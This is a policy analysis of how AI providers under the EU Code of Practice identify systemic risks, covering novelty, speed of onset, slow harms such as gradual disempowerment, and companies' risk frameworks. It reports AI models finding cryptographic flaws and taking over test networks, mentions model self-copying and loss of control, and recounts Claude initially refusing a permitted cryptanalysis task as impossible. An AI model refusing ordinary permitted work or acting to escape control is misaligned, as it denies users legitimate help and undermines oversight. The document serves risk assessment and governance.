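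Under the Act's wording, a risk that the most advanced models no longer make worse probably stops being systemic. This should happen less often than it might seem, because the best models usually keep improving. A model that helps with five steps of a dangerous procedure still adds to the risk when downloadable models help with two. The four specified risks also stay on every signatory's list of systemic risks. For other risks, the best time to assess the spread of a capability is when it first appears in the most advanced models. A provider can then reasonably foresee that other models will soon have it, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

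How soon depends on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, and estimates of that lag vary with the measure. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months on several benchmarks. In 2025, it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In late 2026, the lag is still a matter of months.

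These are estimates of general ability, and the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. They also leave out unreleased models, so the gap with the strongest existing models is larger. Still, a three-month lag would be shorter than the six months between routine updates of a Model Report, so a provider's claim that a capability is unique to the frontier could become false before its next report.

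*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the scrutiny of a downloadable model on how its capabilities compare with those of the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model that matches them would follow standard evaluation protocols. This divides limited testing resources sensibly, but it could underestimate the risk from a slightly weaker model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The framework includes the caveat that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm the model might eventually cause.

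### Cryptography in 2026: an old kind of flaw, found by AI

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

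The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, and the method doesn't work on other signature schemes.

Broken cryptography isn't a new harm. Researchers had already found several of NIST's earlier candidates insecure, and they broke one, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. The method behind Anthropic's results wasn't very new either. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and combines well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

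The novelty is that a language model can now find such flaws. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice. Anthropic adds that only a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. If so, the ability to find such flaws meets the specificity condition, although the flaws themselves are of a familiar type.

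HAWK alone couldn't have had a significant impact on the Union market, because nobody had deployed it. But in a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Three days earlier, on 2 December, ONCD, NSA and CISA, three US agencies responsible for cybersecurity, had said that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but present no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

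The two companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so only the ability to find them is new. A cipher's long record of surviving attack shows how well it has resisted human effort. If a machine can search more thoroughly and with less effort, that record is a poor guide to the future. A provider that used the past 20 years to estimate the chance of a cipher being broken would probably get a figure that is too low.

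The discoveries also show how quickly a risk might stop being specific to one company. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, and they say in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Both companies now plan to move their systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They have prudently not published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether a weaker or downloadable model could find the same flaws.

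Under the Code, a signatory can list automated vulnerability discovery as a risk without relying on novelty, because the definition of cyber offence, a specified risk, mentions it. Considering novelty is still useful because it gives the provider a reason to test what the model can find now and to give less weight to historical failure rates.

### Estimating a risk without a track record

When there is little data, people rely more on judgement, which unfamiliarity may distort. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards. Their answers followed two main patterns, which were dread of hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, and unfamiliarity with hazards that seemed new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, groups of students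 and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Many AI risks are both dreaded and unfamiliar, so a panel of assessors might overrate them and underrate ordinary risks such as fraud. But Slovic found that perceived risk was more closely related to dread than to unfamiliarity, so his work gives only limited support to the idea that people exaggerate risks just because they are new. He also did not conclude that the public was simply wrong. The experts' rankings mostly followed expected yearly deaths, whereas the public also cared about factors such as the potential for catastrophe, which Article 3(65) arguably covers too.

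Slovic also observed that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more alarm than a deadly train crash, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. This can be reasonable, since the first failure of a poorly understood technology can greatly change estimates of its risk, while another train crash adds little to what engineers know about railways.

A lack of precedent is also poor evidence of safety. Suppose powerful models have been in use for three years without causing a certain kind of disaster. If the yearly probability of such a disaster is 1 per cent, the chance of three years without one is about 97 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the chance is still about 73 per cent. Three years without a disaster therefore do little to show which probability is right, although one is ten times the other.

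A lack of precedent isn't evidence of danger either. A provider needs some positive reason to think the harm could happen, such as a test result, a near miss or a plausible route from the model's abilities to the harm. The Code treats limited evidence differently at each stage of the assessment.

Under the precautionary principle in the Code's recitals, a provider identifying risks should consider where current trends are heading. Suppose 200,000 people in the EU use chatbots that imitate dead relatives, and the number doubles every six months. In two years there would be 3.2 million users, so the provider shouldn't dismiss the effects just because the user base is small today. The extrapolation is evidence that the impact could be significant, but not that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities.

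When the provider analyses a systemic risk, open-ended testing can reveal properties of the model that nobody had predicted and that a fixed set of questions would miss. The Code ties this testing to risks the provider has already identified, which is a weakness. But every signatory has to test for the four specified risks, and an unexpected result there could reveal another risk to add to the list.

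Exploration also has to be persistent, because a tester who accepts a model's first answer can wrongly conclude that it lacks a capability. In the same research that produced the HAWK attack, Anthropic asked Claude to look for better attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. After more encouragement and several days' work, the model found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though it has no practical use against the full cipher.

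Checking such results can take longer than producing them. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. A provider could therefore overestimate a new ability if it counted unchecked, apparent discoveries.

When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, its safety margin has to cover weak tests and failed safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say it should also allow for improvements in the model after the assessment. They mention the accuracy of similar past assessments as one factor. Suppose a provider will accept a model only if amateurs using it succeed at a dangerous task less than 40 per cent of the time. In tests, they succeed 31 per cent of the time. The provider's earlier tests underestimated success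 by as much as 8 percentage points, and it expects new tools to add another 5. The adjusted figure is 44 per cent, so the model fails.

The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size. A provider that has tested many similar models can calculate the margin from its past errors. When a harm is newly feasible, the provider has few past errors to use, so it should set a wider margin and narrow it only as results from real use come in.

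## Speed of onset: fast harms, slow harms and time to respond

A provider can use results from real use to correct a poor risk estimate, but only if the harm develops slowly enough for the provider to act on those results. The final Code's list of characteristics includes speed but not intent or novelty. Samwald and colleagues describe a high-velocity risk as one that "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations".

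The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* referred to harm that might outpace "existing mitigations and decision-making systems". The final text leaves out decision-making systems. A provider should still count the time people need to make decisions, because a safeguard can't prevent harm until someone decides to use it.

### What velocity measures

Velocity, or speed of onset, is how fast a risk turns into harm once it begins to materialise. Suppose criminals use a model to attack water companies. Velocity is high if dozens of towns lose their water within hours of the first attack, however long the model took to develop.

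The pace of AI progress is therefore a separate matter. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. In April 2026 a model took over AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. AISI has since reported that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. These results show how soon a dangerous ability may appear, not how quickly an attack would do damage. AISI's exercise had no active defenders, so it couldn't measure whether a response would be fast enough to stop an attack.

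The Code deals with the pace of progress elsewhere, where it requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Fast progress leaves everyone less time to prepare, but the harm that follows may be quick or slow.

The speed at which a harm spreads to new people or places can contribute to high velocity, but fast spread and high velocity can also occur separately. An update might put a more engaging companion chatbot on 50 million phones overnight, while the users' friendships take two years to fade. An attack might wreck one chemical plant in ten minutes without spreading to another.

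How quickly a harm happens differs from how quickly people notice it. A thief can copy a company's files in minutes and go unnoticed for months. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed "visibility", meaning whether a risk is overt or covert while it materialises, separately from velocity. Later drafts dropped visibility, although a hidden harm leaves as little time to respond as a sudden one.

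### How much a harm grows before anyone stops it

Speed matters in relation to response time, which is the time needed to detect a harm, decide what to do and make the measure work. If a harm doubles every *d* days and the response takes *T* days, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). These figures are purely illustrative:

| Harm doubles every | Growth if the response takes 10 days | Growth if the response takes 5 days |
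|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 30 days | 1.26 times | 1.12 times |

If the harm starts with ten hacked companies, responding after ten days leaves 10,240 victims in the fast case and about 13 in the slow one. Responding after five days instead would spare 9,920 companies in the fast case and only one or two in the slow one.

The growth depends on the ratio of *T* to *d*, so a slow harm can do as much damage as a fast one if the response is slow enough. A harm that doubles every 30 days also grows 1,024-fold if people take 300 days to stop it. One that doubles every six months grows that much in five years. To keep growth below tenfold, people have to stop the harm within about 3.3 doubling times, which is just over three days for the fast harm in the table and about 100 days for the slow one.

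Real harms don't double forever, because attackers run out of easy victims and people take precautions once they hear of the danger. Some harms don't double at all, because a single event does all the damage at once. A response after such an event can help with repairs but can't reduce the initial damage.

### Why fast risks need safeguards before release

If a harm doubles daily, it grows to 32 times its original size even when the provider takes only five days to respond. The provider has to prevent the harm, slow its growth or have an automatic way to halt it. All of these need preparation before the model goes on the market.

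Slowing the spread of a harm can protect more companies than blocking most of the initial attacks. Suppose ten companies are hacked and the number of victims doubles daily. If a safeguard blocks nine of the ten initial attacks but the remaining one spreads as before, there are 1,024 victims after ten days. If a limit on how many tasks each account can run instead lengthens the doubling time from one day to two, there are 320. Doing both leaves 32. Blocking delays the harm by a fixed number of doublings, while the benefit of slower growth increases the longer the response takes.

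Releasing a model in stages can give the provider some time to respond. Samwald and colleagues suggest limiting access to vetted users at first, widening it as monitoring results come in, or initially withholding the model's parameters from download. Starting with a small group gives the provider a chance to notice problems while few people can cause them. The provider can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so the response may then depend entirely on others.

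Speed adds little to a risk if the response is faster. Suppose a faulty model approves 5,000 wrong payments in a minute, but the bank holds every payment for a day and an automatic check cancels all the wrong ones, so nobody loses any money. "High" velocity has no fixed value for the same reason. A harm that develops over a week is fast if a parliament has to respond to it, but slow if a spam filter can. A provider that calls a risk fast or slow should name the expected response and who would carry it out.

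### Software flaws: days to exploit, weeks to repair

Computer security has some of the best measurements of how quickly harm arrives and how quickly people respond. When someone publicly discloses a flaw in a program, attackers can start working out how to use it, while defenders have to install the repair, called a patch, if one exists.

Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure, and 71 per cent of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked occurred within the first week. Of the 43 flaws involved, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user.

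Repairs take much longer. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The telecommunications company Verizon, in its yearly study of data breaches, put the median time to a full patch at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. *Verizon DBIR* (Help Net Security, 2026) also reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, down from 38 per cent.

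The gap between 43 and 87 days shows how much these figures depend on the sample and method. Moody's used February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so its figure doesn't reflect later changes. Still, both medians are many times longer than Rapid7's three days. An attacker who starts in the first week will find many unrepaired systems.

Google's researchers found that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attackers exploited a flaw before a patch existed. However, a few very early attacks can make the average negative even if most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it,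 the average is minus seven days. When attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, faster patching can't prevent the initial break-ins, so defenders need other protections, such as cutting exposed machines off from the rest of the network.

Detection also takes time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. It reports that in 2025, intruders went undetected in a network for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in cases of espionage. The 14-day median is down from 146 days in 2015, a figure cited by SecurityWeek, so defenders don't always fall further behind.

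Kutscher also gives an example of attacks becoming too fast for a routine response. One criminal group often breaks into a network and then hands access to another, which does the serious damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Security staff who left a minor alarm for a few hours might once still have had time to prevent the main attack. With 22 seconds, they need an automatic response. The fall matters because it removed time in which people could act, and a further fall to two seconds would make little difference to them.

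### How much of this speed comes from AI?

There is good evidence that AI can speed up attackers' work. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, given only a rough idea of what it concerned. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, which works badly if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

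Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the annual rate rose by about two-thirds.

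In one of these cases, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and six groups were doing so within seven days. That would be a doubling time of little more than a day, though six groups are far too few to establish a rate.

Attackers seem to use AI less than the surge in discovered vulnerabilities might suggest. Pogorelec reports that AI played an operational part in only 8 per cent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that AI-driven discovery has surged, but he thinks a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon's data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted research, so the slower patching Verizon found must have had other causes.

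So defenders were already slower than attackers before the newest models came into use. A provider has to estimate how much its own model shortens the attack or lengthens the response. It can't count the full gap between three days and 87 days as a risk the model creates.

A model could lengthen response times just by finding more flaws. If a company's staff can repair 100 flaws a month and 120 arrive, the backlog after a year is 240, and staff take 2.4 months to reach a new flaw unless they prioritise it. These numbers are illustrative, but Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which organisations patched more in 2025 and still fell behind. The same models could also write and test repairs, which would shorten the backlog.

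### A market crash that lasted minutes

Automated systems in financial markets can act faster than people can decide. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor's computer program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to American share prices. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission (2010) reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored price and time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and led the program to sell faster.

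Prices fell by several per cent within minutes. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard that the exchange had already installed paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price then stabilised and began to recover. A committee could not have met in time to order the pause.

The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' recent values. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares the following month. A provider that builds an emergency stop into its own service faces the same difficulty if the harm can continue through someone else's service.

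The flash crash is also evidence against treating speed as decisive. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the cancellations undid some of the worst losses. A slower decline with no recovery would have done more damage. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, so the market recovered long before anyone fully understood what had happened.

### The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents

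The Code sets deadlines for telling the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, about a serious incident. Barring exceptional circumstances, the time allowed for the initial report depends on the type of harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
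| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The order roughly follows how quickly outsiders might need to act. But the reporting period starts only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. If investigators take 14 days to find an intruder and the provider then uses its full five days, the AI Office learns of the breach on day 19 at the earliest. By then, a harm that doubled daily would be more than 500,000 times its original size, unless it had already reached everyone it could affect.

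Reporting an incident warns the authorities and may help other companies prepare, but it doesn't contain the harm. The provider has a separate duty to keep its risks acceptable. For fast harms, reporting deadlines are therefore a poor substitute for safeguards that already work on the first day.

Another reason the system suits slow harms badly is that a provider must give at least approximate start and end dates for the incident and describe the chain of events. A cyberattack has these, but a gradual loss of trust in news, or of workers' ability to check a machine's advice, may never produce one event that triggers a report. Providers must include related patterns from their monitoring, which could help reveal a trend, but only once there is a serious incident to report.

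### Speed and delay in older approaches to risk

Risk managers used speed as a criterion long before the AI Act. In 2012, COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, published a risk management guide called *Risk Assessment in Practice*. The guide defines speed of onset as the time between an event and the moment a company first feels its effects. Its sample scale runs from very slow (a year or more) to almost instantaneous, with little or no warning.

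COSO adds speed of onset to the usual measures of likelihood and impact to help companies plan their responses. It also rates vulnerability, which includes how prepared and adaptable a company is. Together, the two ratings come close to comparing speed of onset with response time. However, COSO's definition has a weakness for AI risks because it covers only the time until the first effect. A new hiring tool might have its first effects in a week and its serious ones in five years.

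*A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn, 2002) treats delay as a reason for more concern. Its criteria for judging risks to society include the "delay effect", a long gap between the initial event and the damage. It names one class of risk after Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. These risks are probable and severe, but people neglect them because the damage lies far in the future. Climate change is the standard example.

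COSO seems to disagree with Klinke and Renn about speed of onset because they have different responders in mind. A company's managers can usually act on a problem they expect in two years, so they worry most about one that arrives tomorrow. A society may know about a danger for decades and still fail to agree on a remedy, so even a slow harm can arrive before it responds.

### Slow harms that are hard to undo

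The main objection to emphasising speed is that some of the largest AI risks might build up gradually. Each step could look harmless or even helpful, and the damage might be impossible to reverse by the time it became obvious.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight, vote and create.
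2. AI could replace much of this human participation by doing the same things better or more cheaply.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and tools such as votes and strikes lose some of their force.
4. Companies and states that refuse to make the change fall behind competitors that accept it.
5. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For example, people with less economic power find it harder to influence politics.
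6. People could eventually lose so much influence that they have no way to regain it.

In this scenario, every model might do exactly what its owner asks while people lose control of the institutions that use the models. The specified risk of loss of control may not cover this, since its definition concerns control of "a model". A provider would have to consider the danger under other headings, such as concentration of power or risks to democratic processes.

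The first step has some historical support. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues can listen less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them as heavily. But the evidence is mixed, and Norway is a counterexample, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The last step is much more speculative. People who saw their influence shrinking could pass laws to protect it, tax AI companies or use AI advisers to work out what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that these remedies require the influence that people would be losing. That makes early action important, but it doesn't show that people would fail to take it.

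In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk arises when smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society so much that a shock it would once have survived can make it collapse.

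Suppose a country's emergency services can handle 100 major incidents at once, and that this capacity falls by 2 per cent a month as experienced staff leave and their replacements rely on unreliable automated advice. For almost three years, the services could still handle a cyberattack that caused 50 incidents at once. After that, the same attack would overwhelm them, although no single month brought a noticeable change. An assessor could easily miss this by studying only the attack, which would make the harm look sudden, or only the staffing, which would look like a slow and fairly minor problem.

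Kasirzadeh's argument is stronger as a warning about method than as a forecast, because the scenario shows how separate harms could combine but can't establish how likely that is. Societies also recover between shocks, so a provider would need evidence that damage was building up faster than they recovered.

Financial crises are better documented. *The financial cycle and macroeconomics* (Borio, 2012), by an economist then at the Bank for International Settlements, reviews evidence that credit and property prices tend to rise and fall together over much longer periods than the ordinary business cycle, often 16 years or more. During the boom, high asset prices make borrowers look safe, so banks lend more, which pushes prices higher still. Borio calls it a paradox that the financial system looks strongest when it is most fragile. Visible harm can then arrive within days.

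The Code refers to how rapidly a risk can "materialise" but doesn't explain when materialising begins. A banking crisis is slow if measured from the first reckless loans but fast if measured from the first bank failure, so a provider could choose whichever starting point gave the answer it wanted. It would do better to record both the length of the build-up and the speed of the collapse, because they call for different measures. The first draft's label "continuously changing" at least allowed for a risk that speeds up.

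AI could produce a similar pattern. Companies might spend ten years handing work to a few models and losing the staff who knew how to do it without them. If one of those models then failed, the disruption could begin within minutes, and the companies would have nobody to take over the work.

### Does listing only high velocity favour sudden harms?

Under the Code, a provider can't remove a risk from its list just because the harm would take 20 years, since high velocity isn't one of the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. Gradual disempowerment might well have all three essential characteristics. It would depend on models capable enough to replace most human work, affect society as a whole, and spread through the products built on those models.

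Slow harms can have several of the other contributing characteristics. Democracy is hard to restore once lost, dependence on a model increases with its reach, and one institution's decline can set off another's. The precautionary principle also supports looking ahead.

It is also reasonable to give sudden harms some priority, because a company about to release a model may be the only one able to prevent a harm that would be over in an hour. If a harm develops slowly and people can see and reverse it, legislators, courts and customers have time to act.

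The list of six characteristics probably still favours sudden harms, because a provider can cite a risk's speed, but not its slowness, as an extra reason to include it. The effect would be small if the provider treated the list only as a guide, but it grows when the provider's other tools also favour sudden harms. Capability tests last days or weeks, the incident rules apply only after an event, and some companies' own policies track only harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". An assessor may therefore have more to write about a cyberattack than about a slower harm.

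Restoring visibility to the Code's list of relevant characteristics would be more useful than adding "low velocity", which would not help because every risk would then qualify as either fast or slow. Like a fast harm, one that people are unlikely to notice in time is dangerous because the response comes too late. Providers can already take visibility into account, since the list is open. They should avoid counting speed twice if their severity estimate already includes the growth it causes.

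For each candidate risk, a provider could estimate how fast the harm would grow, who would notice it and how long they would need to stop it. The estimates for slow harms would be rough, but the provider would have more chances to improve them. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to review their safety framework at least every 12 months, considering how people will use their models over the following year. A harm that doubled every six months would grow fourfold between annual reviews. That often leaves time to act if someone has been measuring the harm since the first review.

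## How AI companies choose which risks to track

OpenAI and Meta had their own rules for choosing risks before the final Code appeared. Each reserves its most demanding tests and safeguards for risks that meet every criterion on a short list, including that the harm must be immediate or beyond repair. Signatories use the Code's characteristics to decide which risks are systemic, so a risk can meet one set of criteria and not the other.

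Companies have practical reasons, including cost, to be selective about which risks they track. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models adds roughly 20 per cent to their computing costs.

### Five criteria at OpenAI and four at Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. For each release the framework covers, OpenAI measures the model's abilities in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "Research Categories" cover abilities that OpenAI thinks could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

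OpenAI requires a Tracked Category to create a risk that meets five criteria. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) has four. The two sets overlap heavily, and OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier Meta framework partly informed its own.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | A causal path exists, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate |
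| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe or catastrophic | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects |
| Net new | Nobody can bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI | Nobody can bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools and no general-purpose AI |
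| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | The same |

Meta's wording is current as of its April 2026 revision. OpenAI's may soon change, because the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which it had drafted in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the background to the rewrite, which includes a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the framework's highest level for cyber capability. The existing framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

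### What "net new" means

A risk can be net new even if the harm has happened many times before, because novelty here means new feasibility. Both companies ask whether someone could already cause the harm at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same skills. People have used biological weapons before, but an amateur making one would be net new if no amateur could have made one with the tools of 2021.

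Meta applies the criterion to fraud. One of the catastrophic outcomes it tracks is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through scams in which AI chooses the victims, wins their trust, runs tens of thousands of fake accounts and launders the money. Meta hasn't signed the Code, yet it names fraud as a risk, while signatories have to make the case for including it because the drafters removed it from the final text.

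The companies' "net new" test differs from the test in Article 3(65), which asks whether a risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The companies compare a world with advanced AI to one without it, whereas the EU test, on its most defensible reading, requires comparing the most advanced models with weaker ones. Suppose fraudsters could cheat 200 people a month with 2021 tools, and 1,000 with either a weaker AI model or one of the most advanced. The extra 800 victims are net new, but the risk isn't specific to frontier capabilities because the weaker model enables just as much fraud. A provider that has already found a risk to be net new therefore still needs to compare its model with weaker ones for EU purposes.

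Novelty also affects how strictly OpenAI treats a risk it tracks. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

Meta's highest risk level can cover novel catastrophic risks whose probability or severity the company can't estimate with current methods. This fits awkwardly with Meta's first criterion. If nobody can simulate a poorly understood danger, Meta may never list it, but if it did, the same lack of understanding would justify the strictest treatment.

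### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

Because this criterion uses the word "or", a harm can meet it either by being felt at once or by being impossible to repair. A blackout meets it because people feel the effects immediately, even if engineers restore the power two days later. A permanent loss of democratic control could meet it even if it took 20 years, because nobody could repair it. Read literally, the criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a likely example, since it can take months to develop and many people could recover.

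Meta seems to apply the criterion more strictly than that. It says that some catastrophic harms may fail its criteria because they "unfold gradually" or because people can partly remedy them. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes, which the framework doesn't describe. Slow harms may also fail the plausibility criterion, because a company can simulate a cyberattack in a week but can't easily simulate a generation of workers losing their skills.

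Meta's framework does include one slow harm. People might rely on AI to supervise other AI systems for so long that they can no longer do it themselves, and then be unable to intervene when something goes wrong. Meta lists this as an emerging scenario that needs more research, so it doesn't yet trigger the framework's safeguards.

Companies could include more of these risks by adapting Meta's approach to loss of control. Meta accepts that it may be unable to foresee what catastrophe would follow, or when, so it tracks failures in its ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in operation, both of which would help prevent a catastrophe. Similarly, for slow harms, a company might not be able to measure the eventual damage to a hospital that depends on AI, but it could measure how many doctors can still make a diagnosis without AI.

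### When every criterion is a veto

If a company tracks only risks that meet every criterion, adding a criterion can only shorten its list of tracked risks. Suppose a company considers 100 risks, each criterion excludes a fifth of them, and the criteria are independent. Five criteria would leave about 33 risks, and six would leave about 26. By contrast, a risk can be systemic under the Code even if it lacks one of the contributing characteristics, such as high velocity.

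The Code also excludes a risk that fails a single criterion, since a risk must meet all three essential characteristics. But those characteristics don't include speed, reversibility, ease of measurement or a minimum number of deaths. The recruitment model, for example, wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants from a minority group. Even if each of them lost €10,000, the total of €200 million would be roughly a thousandth of the financial damage that OpenAI counts as severe, so OpenAI's list would exclude the risk on that criterion. Under the Code, the provider would still have to ask whether advanced capabilities had made the discrimination worse and whether it significantly affected the Union market.

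A strict list of criteria lets outsiders check a company's reasoning and keeps the company from spreading its testers over dozens of minor problems. Measurability is the hardest criterion to defend as a strict requirement, because a risk can be just as large when there is no good test for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with its Research Categories, for which it commits to developing better tests and studying how the harm might happen. A provider with obligations in the EU could sensibly use such a list to prioritize its systemic risks, but it needs a separate analysis to identify them.

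### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI chose in 2025

Most companies have been less explicit. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, set the public safety policies of eight companies beside the relevant measures of the Code. It compared how the companies identified known risks, how they looked for unknown ones, and how they modelled the routes to harm. It found no public safety framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI and Meta had explicit criteria. Its findings on the other three companies were:

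| Company and date of policy | Risks listed | How the company chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations as an emerging risk | Discussions with experts, forecasters and other companies, plus commissioned and public research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Misuse (weapons, cyber and harmful manipulation); machine-learning research; misalignment, as an exploratory category | "Early research" into which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm, with no formal method described |
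| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | No formal process described, though xAI set thresholds of deaths and economic damage for catastrophic misuse |

Anthropic described whom it consulted but not what would have persuaded it to add a risk. OpenAI had five criteria, including whether a harm is net new, so an outsider can at least argue about whether a harm meets them. Clear criteria don't guarantee broader coverage, however. OpenAI didn't track harmful manipulation, but Google DeepMind did, even though it described no formal method.

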